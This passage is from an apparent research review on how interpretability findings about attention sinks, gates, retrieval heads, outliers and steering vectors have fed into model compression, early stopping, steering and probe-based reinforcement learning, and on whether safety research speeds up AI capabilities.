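In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the released model depends on the tables. When they set all the entries to zero, accuracy on PopQA fell by 36.8 percentage points, from about 52% to 16%. The model still gave well-formed answers, but the facts were wrong. The drop measures how much the trained model relies on the tables, not how much adding them improved it. In January's controlled comparison, adding Engram raised PopQA accuracy by only 0.2 points. The gain may be bigger in the released model, which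 is much larger and had far more training, but we can't determine it by removing the tables.

Chen and colleagues also looked at when the gate opens. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", it was almost closed at "The" and most open at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". They used this pattern to store most entries very coarsely and read extra detail only when the gate's value was high. The tables then took up about an eighth as much GPU memory, and the PopQA score fell by about one point. Here, analyzing a model's internals did prompt an efficiency gain, in a component less than a year old.

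Alibaba has adopted a similar memory. According to Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a gated n-gram table in its second layer, which uses sequences of two and three tokens and keeps the convolution.

### Persistence and credit

These components add to the evidence that Chan's doubt about lasting gains was too strong for open models. Learned sinks work in a model with 117 billion parameters and Engram in one with about 750 billion, and Alibaba has kept its gate for more than one generation of models. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard tests of agents, though not on tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss gives a rare view of a design choice at a leading American company, but it doesn't show what the company uses in its best models.

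The bitter lesson may explain why these ideas have lasted better than H3. H3 built one particular circuit into the network, whereas a sink logit or a gate only lets a head contribute little or nothing, and the model learns when to do so during training. Engram builds in the ability to look something up, but the contents of its tables are learned. Its benefit also grows with size, at least over the range that Cheng and colleagues tested, where the loss fell steadily as they increased the memory from about 260,000 slots to 10 million. In these cases, studying a model's internals helped researchers find a general ability that the architecture lacked.

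Interpretability deserves the least credit for Qwen's gate, the component with the best-documented gains. The gate came from an architecture experiment, and most of its effect on perplexity doesn't depend on removing the sink. The sink logit has a much clearer connection to earlier findings, but OpenAI hasn't published how much it helps. Engram has a stated link to interpretability and measured gains, but its designers had several other reasons to try it.

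None of these teams was doing safety research when it made the improvement. The logit lens came from a forum closely associated with AI safety, but Cheng and colleagues used it to explain a model they had already built. These cases therefore strengthen the evidence that looking inside models helps people improve them, but add little evidence that safety research speeds up AI.

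## Pruning, quantisation and cache compression guided by model internals

Compression usually starts from a finished model, so it gives a cleaner test of the value of understanding a model's internals than learned sinks, gates and lookup tables, which are added during training. An engineer can remove a tenth of a network by choosing parts based on what they do, remove a tenth of the same network by choosing the parts with the smallest weights, and compare the results.

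### Removing heads and layers

Voita and colleagues (2019) found in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* that a few attention heads in an English-to-Russian translation model had recognisable functions. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some linked grammatically related words such as a verb and its object, and some picked out rare words. They then gave every head a gate and trained the model with a penalty on open gates. The specialised heads were the last to close. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, lowered the model's score by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations.

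This is a mixed precedent because the training procedure selected which heads to remove without using any information about their functions. Knowing those functions helped explain the result but wasn't needed to achieve it.

Engineers can also remove whole layers. ShortGPT, a 2024 method, scores a layer by how much it turns the vectors that pass through it:

influence = 1 − cos(vector before, vector after)

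averaged over many tokens. A layer that hardly changes their direction scores close to 0 and goes first. The easiest layers to remove are often late in the network, and Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, connect this to attention sinks. They score each head by the average share of its attention that goes to the first token. When they switched off single heads in three models, those with high scores made almost no difference on MMLU, and most of these heads were in later layers. Their method removes the heads with the highest scores and does no retraining.

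They compared it with two simpler rules. Weight magnitude removes the parts with the smallest weights. Wanda, a popular method from 2023, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activations it receives. These are accuracies in percent at a pruning ratio of 12.5%; GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems that a model solves step by step:

| Model and test | Unpruned | Weight magnitude | Wanda | Sink score |
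|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, eight multiple-choice tests | 64.8 | 54.3 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, same tests | 64.9 | 50.2 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, GSM8K | 39.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 86.1 | 1.7 | 18.8 | 31.7 |

The sink score is clearly the best of the three rules, and the pruning barely lowers accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But on GSM8K, Qwen3 4B lost nearly two-thirds of its accuracy. The reduction in size is also small. Attention accounts for about a third of a layer's weights in the classic design, so removing one head in eight shrinks the layer by only about 4%.

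Larger cuts gave less consistent results. At a 25% pruning ratio on Llama 3.1 8B, the sink score kept more multiple-choice accuracy than Wanda (63.1% against 57.2%) but had much worse perplexity (20.6 against 10.8). When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of that model's layers, deleting the last layers first kept more accuracy than using sink scores (42.6% against 39.0%). Both results are so far below the original model's 67.3% that the difference between them hardly matters.

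The method may also soon stop being useful. Sok and colleagues point out that their score would no longer rank heads if a model had another place to put unneeded attention, and OpenAI's gpt-oss already has one.

### Quantisation and the outlier problem

Quantisation stores each number as an integer times a step that many numbers share. With 8 bits, the integers typically run from −127 to 127, so the step must be at least the largest value divided by 127. One huge value therefore makes the step too coarse for the smaller values that share it. The massive activations in Llama 2 7B reached about 2,000, while the median was 0.2. If all the activations shared one step, it would be about 16, and every activation below about 8 would round to zero. If the system stored the huge values separately and the rest stayed below 6, the step would be 0.047, and the median of 0.2 would be stored as 0.19.

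Protecting outliers in this way made 8-bit language models practical. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) found that in models with at least 6.7 billion parameters, a handful of vector entries held outliers throughout the network, making up about 0.1% of the values. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing an equal number of random entries raised it by about 0.1%. Storing the outliers in 16 bits and the rest in 8 roughly halved the memory a model needs, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

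A small share of the weights causes much of the error from quantisation. AWQ, a 2023 method, protects about 1% of the weights. It chooses them by the size of the activations they multiply, which works much better than choosing them by their own size. It scales these weights up before rounding and scales the matching activations down by the same factor. This keeps their product the same but reduces the error from rounding those weights.

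A rotation instead spreads each outlier over many entries. For a rotation matrix R,

Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx)

so a developer can build Rᵀ into the weights beforehand and quantise Rx instead of x. Take x = (8, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2) and 4-bit integers from −7 to 7. Without rotation, the step is 8/7, or about 1.14, and the three small entries all become zero. A suitable rotation turns x into (4.2, 3.6, 4.2, 4.0). The step is now 0.6, and rounding changes only the last entry, to 4.2. Rotating back gives (8.1, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3). The small entries survive, and the total squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.04.

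QuaRot, a 2024 method, used rotations to store the weights, activations and cache of Llama 2 70B at 4 bits per value. This cut the memory they need to about a quarter, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tests.

None of these methods requires knowing what the outliers do. Protecting them requires finding them, but applying a random rotation doesn't. Explanations mostly came later. In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced the uneven use of vector entries to Adam, the usual training algorithm. *Quantizable Transformers* links the outliers to idle attention heads, which is more useful to engineers because it suggests how to train models with fewer outliers. Su and colleagues report in their survey that gated attention reduces both attention sinks and the damage from quantisation.

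Interpretability has a more direct role in *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025), which uses knowledge localisation to decide which weights to protect for a particular task. It cites Neel Nanda's attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. The paper borrows a method from interpretability research in the narrow sense, but uses it to refine the existing strategy of protecting selected weights, which already worked.

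### Retrieval heads and the KV cache

The case for knowing what heads do is stronger for the KV cache, where more memory is at stake. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit values, which is the shape of Llama 3 8B. Each token needs a key and a value for every head:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB

With a text of 131,072 tokens, the full cache takes up 16 GiB. If half the heads keep only 256 tokens each, their share falls from 8 GiB to 16 MiB, and the whole cache shrinks to about 8 GiB. The weights take up another 15 GiB, so one conversation needs about a quarter less memory in total. A server with many users gains more, because it can fit nearly twice as many conversations of this length into the memory left after loading the weights.

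This only works if someone can tell which heads need the distant tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch facts from far back. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text, asked the model about it, and watched each head as the model answered. They counted a token as copied by a head if the head attended most to that same token in the hidden sentence. The retrieval score is then

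score = number of the sentence's tokens that the head copied / number of tokens in the sentence

After about 600 such tests per model, only around 5% of heads had an average score above 0.1. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model they tested got less than half of the hidden information right. Switching off 50 random heads did much less harm. The models still wrote fluently without their retrieval heads but made up facts.

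Wu and colleagues suggested that cache compression should take these heads into account. Guangxuan Xiao, who was one of them and had also led the StreamingLLM study, followed this up six months later. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, give each key-value head a gate α between 0 and 1:

output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × streaming attention

DuoAttention gives each attention head a gate that mixes full attention with streaming attention, which sees only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. It trains the gates on long texts with ten hidden passkeys and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The training objective favours gates that keep the model's final activations close to the original ones, and a penalty pushes every gate towards zero. Heads whose gates stay high keep a full cache, and the others get a short one.

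A quarter of the heads in Llama 2 7B and half of those in Llama 3 8B needed a full cache. Memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.55 and 1.67 respectively, and generation was up to 2.18 and 1.50 times as fast. Combining the method with quantisation let Llama 3 8B handle 3.3 million tokens on one 80-gigabyte chip, 6.4 times as many as before. Llama 3 70B scored 47.1% on a programming test with half its cache, compared with 47.9% with the full cache. Three methods that don't distinguish retrieval heads from streaming heads scored between 5.6% and 36.1% with the same amount of cache.

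Unlike the earlier study's retrieval score, the gates measure how the output changes when a head loses its distant tokens, whether or not the head copies anything. Xiao and colleagues also tested rules based on attention patterns, which are closer to the retrieval score, and found that they picked the wrong heads much more often. The difference in scoring may also explain why half the heads in Llama 3 8B need a full cache although only around 5% are retrieval heads. This is partly because four attention heads share each key-value head, so one retrieval head forces the whole group to keep its cache. But if 5% of heads were scattered at random among groups of four, only about 19% of the groups would contain one. Many of the other heads that need a full cache presumably use distant tokens for something other than retrieval.

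*CateKV* (2026) found that DuoAttention's accuracy drops noticeably if fewer than 30% of heads keep a full cache, so compression soon reaches a limit. *SGD-KV* (2026) scores heads by their role in summarisation. It tested these scores by letting the low-scoring 75% of heads keep the full cache instead of the top 25%. Performance fell substantially, so head scores do carry useful information.

*Cache Me If You Can* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), an independent comparison, was less favourable to DuoAttention. It measured the smallest cache footprint, averaged over the whole run, at which Llama 3.1 8B kept 90% of its performance. DuoAttention needed 49–69% of the full footprint for six kinds of task and about 90% for the other two, travel planning and extracting data from web pages. PyramidKV, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, did better than DuoAttention at answering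 questions from retrieved documents and learning from examples in the prompt, but worse on recall.

Bhaskar and colleagues then built PruLong, which learns the gates by predicting the next token in ordinary books and code. With 70% of heads restricted, it scored 91.4 on recall, compared with 49.2 for DuoAttention and 95.2 for the full model. PruLong still divides heads into local and global ones, but it doesn't use hidden passkeys or any other test of what retrieval heads do. The interpretability finding led to a useful method, but about a year later PruLong relied on that finding less and did better on most tasks.

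### Keeping ten heads out of 512

Knowing which heads retrieve facts seems to help more when a developer wants to replace nearly all the attention in a model. The hybrid models that companies have released typically keep full attention in a fixed fraction of layers. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, switched off each head of Llama 3.2 1B in turn and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in a list. They kept the ten of its 512 heads that mattered most and replaced the rest with state space components. They then trained the hybrid by distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one.

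On tests that depend on retrieval, the hybrid achieved 95% of the original's average score, while a version with no attention heads achieved 49%. Earlier hybrids made by distillation needed at least a quarter of their attention heads to do as well. Because attention handled retrieval, Bick and colleagues could also make the state space components' memory eight times smaller with little loss. Overall, the hybrid needed five to six times less memory than comparable hybrids.

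The 95% average slightly overstates the result because it includes the lookup task the researchers used to choose the heads. Without that task, it is about 93%. They also tested only models with 1–1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may spread retrieval over more heads. This is still the best example here of a method based on understanding heads beating a fixed rule by a wide margin. One of the three researchers, Albert Gu, co-created Mamba.

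### Scoring parts by their effect on the output

Attribution-guided pruning estimates how much worse a model would get without a component, regardless of what the component does. An early example for language models, *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022), estimated each neuron's contribution to a task and removed the least useful neurons without retraining the model. This usually beat the other pruning methods in the paper's tests.

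Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to reasoning. They switch off one attention head at a time and record the increase in loss on a few hundred problems:

Δ(head) = loss without the head − loss with it

The method converts Δ, its measure of a head's importance, into a factor from 1 to 10 and multiplies each of the head's weights by it. It then sets the weights with the lowest products to zero, so a small weight in an important head can survive while a larger one elsewhere is removed. Feed-forward weights get the average factor of the heads in their layer, which is a crude approximation.

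With 10% of its weights removed, Llama 3 8B scored 71.5% on GSM8K when pruned by the attribution method and 59.5% when pruned by Wanda. With 20% removed, the attribution method was far ahead on a set of science questions (70.8% against 43.9%) but behind on GSM8K (65.4% against 72.1%). Wanda's GSM8K score rose by almost 13 points when it removed twice as many weights, which suggests that these comparisons are noisy, so it is hard to tell how much better the attribution method is. Scattered zeros at these levels also save little memory or computation on ordinary hardware, which usually stores and multiplies them like any other number.

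In November 2026, a more careful study, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026), showed how easily attribution goes wrong. It scored heads in four small reasoning models by how much removing them raised the loss on chosen tokens. Scores based on the final answer are a poor guide to which heads matter, because the models have usually stated that answer already in their reasoning, and repeating it is so easy that the loss stays close to zero. Scoring the reasoning tokens instead preserved 28 and 32 percentage points more accuracy in the two models with 1.5 billion parameters. The results for the two larger models were too noisy to settle which tokens work better.

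Using the better score to remove 40 of the 336 heads in one of the smaller models cut its GSM8K accuracy from about 63% to about half that. Using weight magnitude to remove the same number cut it to 1.2%. Measuring what heads do is therefore much better than looking at their size, but pruning them still saves little memory for the accuracy lost. Deleting 12% of the heads removes perhaps 4% of the weights and halves the accuracy, while storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 saves half the memory with almost no loss of accuracy.

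Mishra also found that attribution fails for single neurons, because their effects were too small to measure reliably and often cancelled out. The ranking became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons, which limits how much the method can improve by ranking smaller units.

### What compression breaks

Interpretability can also show what a compressed model has lost. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 in twelve ways and checked a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped. The circuit helps the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Its 26 attention heads include "name movers", which copy the right name to the output. Before pruning, the model got 94.8% of such sentences right.

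Removing half the heads by weight magnitude deleted the circuit's output heads, and accuracy fell to 45.7%, about what guessing would give. Removing 30% of the feed-forward neurons by weight magnitude left all 26 of the circuit's heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7% because the name movers now mostly attended to "John" and copied that name instead.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka warn that perplexity can hide such damage. The model with the reversed circuit had a lower perplexity (74.6) than one with 30% of its heads removed at random (140.1) but did worse on the name task, so perplexity can rank two damaged models wrongly. However, the original model's perplexity was 11.5, so an engineer would have rejected both. The cause of the reversal is also unclear, because the method removes neurons with small weights, but the explanation depends on it removing those with large weights.

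A companion study, *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers. The name circuit did not survive in DistilGPT-2, which got 35.2% right on the name task. But it got 87.3% right on a task that requires a later year than the one given, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. GPT-2 compares the years with an attention head in layer 9 of 12, and DistilGPT-2 has a head with a very similar attention pattern in layer 4 of 6. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that some circuits are easier to compress than others. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two circuits in one pair of small, old models. They also did not retrain after pruning, and retraining might have repaired some of the damage.

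### Who did the analysis

Most of these methods came from people who wanted more efficient models and did their own analysis. Examples are LLM.int8(), AWQ, QuaRot, sink-aware pruning and the hybrid with ten attention heads. Zhang and colleagues might still count some of this work, such as the search for large activations, as mechanistic interpretability, because their list of methods includes the analysis of magnitudes.

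Retrieval heads have the clearest link to safety research. Wu and colleagues call their finding a step forward for mechanistic interpretability, and name induction heads and CopyNet, a 2016 network built to copy words from its input, as their two main inspirations. DuoAttention, which involved two of the same researchers, then built on the finding. A large memory saving in 2024 can thus be traced back to a safety-motivated study of induction heads in 2022. But FastGen had already given heads different caches in 2023 by profiling attention patterns, so the retrieval-head study probably guided and sped up this line of work more than it started it.

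Attribution-guided pruning is harder to credit to interpretability research, because its central idea is much older than the study of transformers. *Optimal Brain Damage* (LeCun et al., 1990) removed the weights whose deletion would raise a network's error least. Interpretability researchers later developed similar measurements to find circuits, and some pruning researchers now use those versions. Quantisation is probably the most widely used of the four techniques, and it draws least on the narrow field. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss with most of its weights already quantised to about 4 bits.

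## Steering and internal signals used to improve performance

Steering and probes, unlike compression, do not make the model smaller. Researchers have used steering to change how a model reasons, and probes to decide when it should stop. Much recent work on these methods uses reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The chain improves the answers, but operators pay for every token, and many of the model's checks on its own work do not change the answer.

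### Steering a model away from second thoughts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used the difference between two average activations to steer models towards shorter reasoning. They had each model solve 1,000 training problems from MATH and split the solutions into paragraphs. They counted paragraphs with words such as "wait" or "alternatively" as rechecking or switching approach, and the rest as carrying out the solution. Then they computed

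S = average activation (carrying out) − average activation (rechecking or switching)

from the activations at the paragraphs' line breaks. When the model later solves a new problem, SEAL adds S at each line break. Suppose activations had only two entries and the averages were (2.0, 1.0) and (0.5, 1.2). S would be (1.5, −0.2), and adding it to an activation of (0.6, 1.1) would give (2.1, 0.9), which is close to the average for carrying out a solution. The details of particular problems mostly cancel out in the averages.

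SEAL's rival was a simple penalty that makes the model less likely to write words such as "wait". These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | With word penalty | With SEAL | Tokens saved by SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 30% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8% | 87.4% | 89.4% | 21% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.4% | 89.4% | 91.0% | 19% |

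The same vectors also raised the smallest model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 18.5% to 28.5%. But the gains nearly vanish in the largest model, and the word penalty produces most of the smallest model's gain on MATH-500 without using the model's internals. The baseline also seems low. Chen and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which can make a small model recheck its work endlessly. DeepSeek, which released the 1.5B model, reported 83.9% on MATH-500 with random sampling and no steering. SEAL may therefore have mostly fixed a problem that a different sampling setting would have avoided.

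A later test supports this reading. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) applied SEAL to Qwen3-1.7B with random sampling on 400 MATH problems. SEAL reduced token use by 18.6% but lowered accuracy by 1.75 percentage points.

Vitenko's own method, VERS, builds the steering vector by editing descriptions of the model's activations. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. The last part of each description predicts the next words. Vitenko replaced this part with a prediction that the solution would continue, at 35 places in a single solution where the model was about to express doubt about its work. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. VERS adds it at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens.

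On all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, VERS reduced token use by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.8 points. A prompt asking the model to solve the problem concisely reduced them by 34.9% and 0.1 points. On MATH-500, VERS reduced token use by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 23.9% and 1.8 points for the prompt. VERS shortens answers more, but anyone who cares about accuracy might reasonably prefer the prompt. On the 322 GSM8K questions that the model didn't reliably solve, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while VERS left it about the same.

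The vector also worked in larger models once Vitenko had fitted a linear map between the models' activations and tuned the strength. In Qwen3-235B, it cut token use on the 400 MATH problems by 35% and lowered the score by 0.8 points. The results were worse on competition problems, where VERS lowered scores by 3.2 to 7.0 points across the four model sizes tested and cut token use by only 11–23%.

This is probably because hard problems need more of their checks, though Vitenko could not rule out other effects of steering. A probe on the activations could predict fairly well whether the next check would turn a wrong answer into a right one, but two attempts to spare the useful checks didn't improve the balance between accuracy and length.

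Other researchers have tried to make steering more flexible. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes ReBalance, which adjusts its steering vector during reasoning to avoid too much or too little thinking. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes RISER, which keeps a library of reasoning vectors and trains a small router to combine them for each question. Such methods are needed because a vector that works on some inputs may do nothing or have the opposite effect on others, according to a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

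### How much accuracy steering could add

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report a much larger gain, but only with help that no deployed system would have. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from 25 reasoning tasks, once with a chain of thought and once with a prompt for an immediate answer. They then copied single activations from the chain-of-thought run into the immediate-answer run and recorded which ones made the model answer correctly.

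For each question, they averaged the activations that worked (c⁺) and those that failed (c⁻), and computed

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

Before the model wrote anything, the last activation of the direct prompt was rotated to point along a direction d, with its length unchanged. This raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for its full chain of thought, and Qwen's from 52% to 86%, compared with 77%. Both models wrote about 19 tokens per question instead of roughly 200.

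However, building d requires knowing the correct answer, because the researchers used it to sort the activations. The direction may therefore partly contain the answer itself. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over each task to get a reusable vector, the gain disappeared. Llama stayed at 46% and Qwen fell to 50%. They suggest training a model to predict the right direction from the question. If this worked, it would be a large capability gain. So far they have shown that good directions exist, but not how to find them without the answer.

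### Stopping when the answer is settled

An operator can cut a model's reasoning short instead of changing how it reasons. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example with Qwen3-32B. The model was asked how old the older of two people will be in ten years if their current ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. Uninterrupted, it reasoned for 1,060 tokens. When the researchers stopped it after 256 tokens and asked for an answer, it gave 112. After 512 tokens, it gave the correct answer, 109. In the full run, it spent the remaining tokens confirming that answer.

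In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for an answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Its answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. Rules for stopping the reasoning early, including one that used a probe, cut about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2%.

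A probe could detect when a reasoning model can stop, without asking the model for trial answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided chains of thought into stretches that each reached an intermediate answer, and had Google's Gemini mark those answers right or wrong. They trained a small probe to predict the mark from the model's activation at the end of each stretch. When the model works on a new problem, the system stops it at the first answer whose probe score exceeds a threshold. On MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B used 24% fewer tokens with a threshold of 0.85, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to 5 percentage points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

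*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise when a language model's final answer, right or wrong, has first appeared in its reasoning. The classifier starts as a copy of the model's last transformer block and makes a prediction at every token. The system stops the reasoning when most of the last ten predictions are that the answer has appeared. This shortened reasoning by 14–55% on average across four sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming.

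These savings look less impressive next to a very simple rule, which is to cut off every question after the same number of tokens. Dong and colleagues compared this rule with two learned ones on Qwen3-8B. They tuned each so that, with high confidence, it would spoil at most 5% of all questions by stopping before the model reached a correct answer. The tokens saved were:

| Stopping rule | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
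|---|---|---|
| Same token limit for every question | 13.7% | 31.1% |
| Probe on activations | 14.1% | 18.9% |
| Classifier on trial answers and their probabilities | 25.2% | 26.0% |

The probe did no better than a token limit on mathematics and clearly worse on the academic questions in MMLU-Pro. The best rule for mathematics used only the model's outputs. The study tested one linear probe on one layer, and it predicted rather poorly, so a better probe might outperform these rules. The probe in the 2025 study separated right from wrong answers more reliably, but it transferred badly between mathematics and logic puzzles.

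Stopping early can make a small model less accurate on hard questions. In one of Vitenko's experiments, stopping Qwen3-1.7B once it had given the same trial answer four times in a row lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting it continue. An answer that looks settled may still be wrong, and later reasoning sometimes corrects it.

Developers can also train a model to reason less. AdaptThink, a fine-tuned version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, used 56% fewer tokens on MATH-500 without losing accuracy, whereas the best stopping rule that Dong and colleagues applied to the original model saved 25%. On MMLU-Pro, the stopping rule saved more than AdaptThink, 28% compared with 20%. Probes are still useful to someone who can't retrain a model, but a company that trains its own models can get much of the same benefit in other ways.

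### Prompts and fine-tuning as rivals

The broadest comparison of steering with other methods is *AxBench*, which Aryaman Arora, Potts and other Stanford researchers published in January 2025. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models write about chosen concepts. A language model graded each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, so repeating one word was not enough to score well. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. Simple differences between average activations were better than SAEs at detecting concepts in text.

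AxBench measures control over what a model writes about, not reasoning ability. But claims about capability gains should be tested against the same baselines, prompting and fine-tuning.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied later that year in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model produce it, and found that few features do both well. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, so they can easily pick one that has little effect on the output. When Arad and colleagues discarded the features with weak effects on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. AxBench therefore underestimated SAEs, but this result doesn't show that they are better than a good prompt.

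Representation fine-tuning has a better claim to be a practical gain. Potts and other Stanford researchers introduced it in *ReFT* (2024), after using similar interventions to test which parts of an activation cause a behaviour. Instead of adding a fixed vector, the main version learns a change that depends on the activation:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R selects a few directions in the activation h. Rh gives the current values along those directions, and Wh + b gives their learned replacements. The method adds the difference, Wh + b − Rh, to the activation along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts only R, W and b. For activations with 4,096 entries and four directions, that is 2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4 = 32,772 parameters at each place where the method intervenes.

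LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune a model with fewer resources, trains small additions to its weights. Representation fine-tuning trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA and did better on common-sense questions, but worse on arithmetic. In AxBench, a version with a single direction was competitive at both steering and detecting concepts. Interpretability research seems to have prompted representation fine-tuning. The gain is modest, though, because LoRA already used few resources, and training fewer parameters hardly reduces the compute needed to run the large model during training.

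### Goodfire's reward from activations

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a high reward. Producing those rewards can cost far more than training the model's parameters. A program can often reward mathematics or code automatically, but a person or a language model has to look up each claim in a biography. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, replaced most of that checking with probes, in a method called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

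Gemma 3 12B responded to about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them by searching the web. Its results served as labels for two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds the claims in a text, and the other estimates whether a claim is false. On held-out examples, the second probe gave a false claim a higher score than a true one about 94% of the time.

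When the probes flag a claim, the system prompts Gemma in a separate context to keep, retract or correct it, and to write any retraction or correction. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, estimate whether the result is good. The reward is that estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, so a correction with a high probe estimate still gets a low reward if it makes no sense. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy, the model being trained, for 360 steps.

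The complete system, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each intervention, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. About 10 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims, 13 from repairing individual claims, and 35 from inserting the repairs into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's post about the paper, reports that inserted repairs already gave the untrained model a 24.9-point reduction. Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring and prompting the model, and only the reduction of about 10 points remains without monitoring.

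The cost saving is much clearer. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search to compute the rewards for the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000. The probes cost about $3,800, or one-ninetieth as much. (Goodfire's post gives about $2,500 for the full training run, so the exact ratio is uncertain.) Asking Gemma to grade its own repairs would also be cheap, but it worked less well. When the system chose among 256 attempts, the probes' choices were good nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. Gemma's activations contained information that was missing from its written grades. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on Gemini's labels while Gemma had only a prompt.

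Prasad and colleagues looked for several side effects. The policy made 63.4 factual claims per answer without inserted repairs, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the policy's 50.9% of the time. Most of the ten standard benchmark scores moved by less than a point, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. These benchmarks may not reveal all the damage. The original model scored only 23.3 on MATH in the researchers' setup, far below Google's published 83.8, so that score is a poor guide to whether its mathematics got worse. Repeated or severe repairs also occasionally made an answer degenerate. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the policy may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, although the researchers also checked many verdicts by hand.

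### Safety, capability or both

Of the false claims that the monitor caught, Gemini judged that the system properly retracted 36%, which makes the model more honest about what it doesn't know, and fixed 22%, which makes its answers better. General benchmark scores did not rise, so by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard this is mainly a safety gain. But a model that makes fewer factual errors is also more useful, and customers will pay for it. The method therefore improved both safety and usefulness, though the safety gain looks larger.

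The method could have a different balance of safety and capability benefits. If probes can provide rewards using few resources on tasks where checking takes many, developers could use reinforcement learning on many more tasks. Prasad and colleagues want to try the method on sycophancy, which is a safety problem, and on making code and reasoning shorter without losing performance, which would be a capability gain. However, the probes need labels from something that can already judge the task, at least in a sample of cases.

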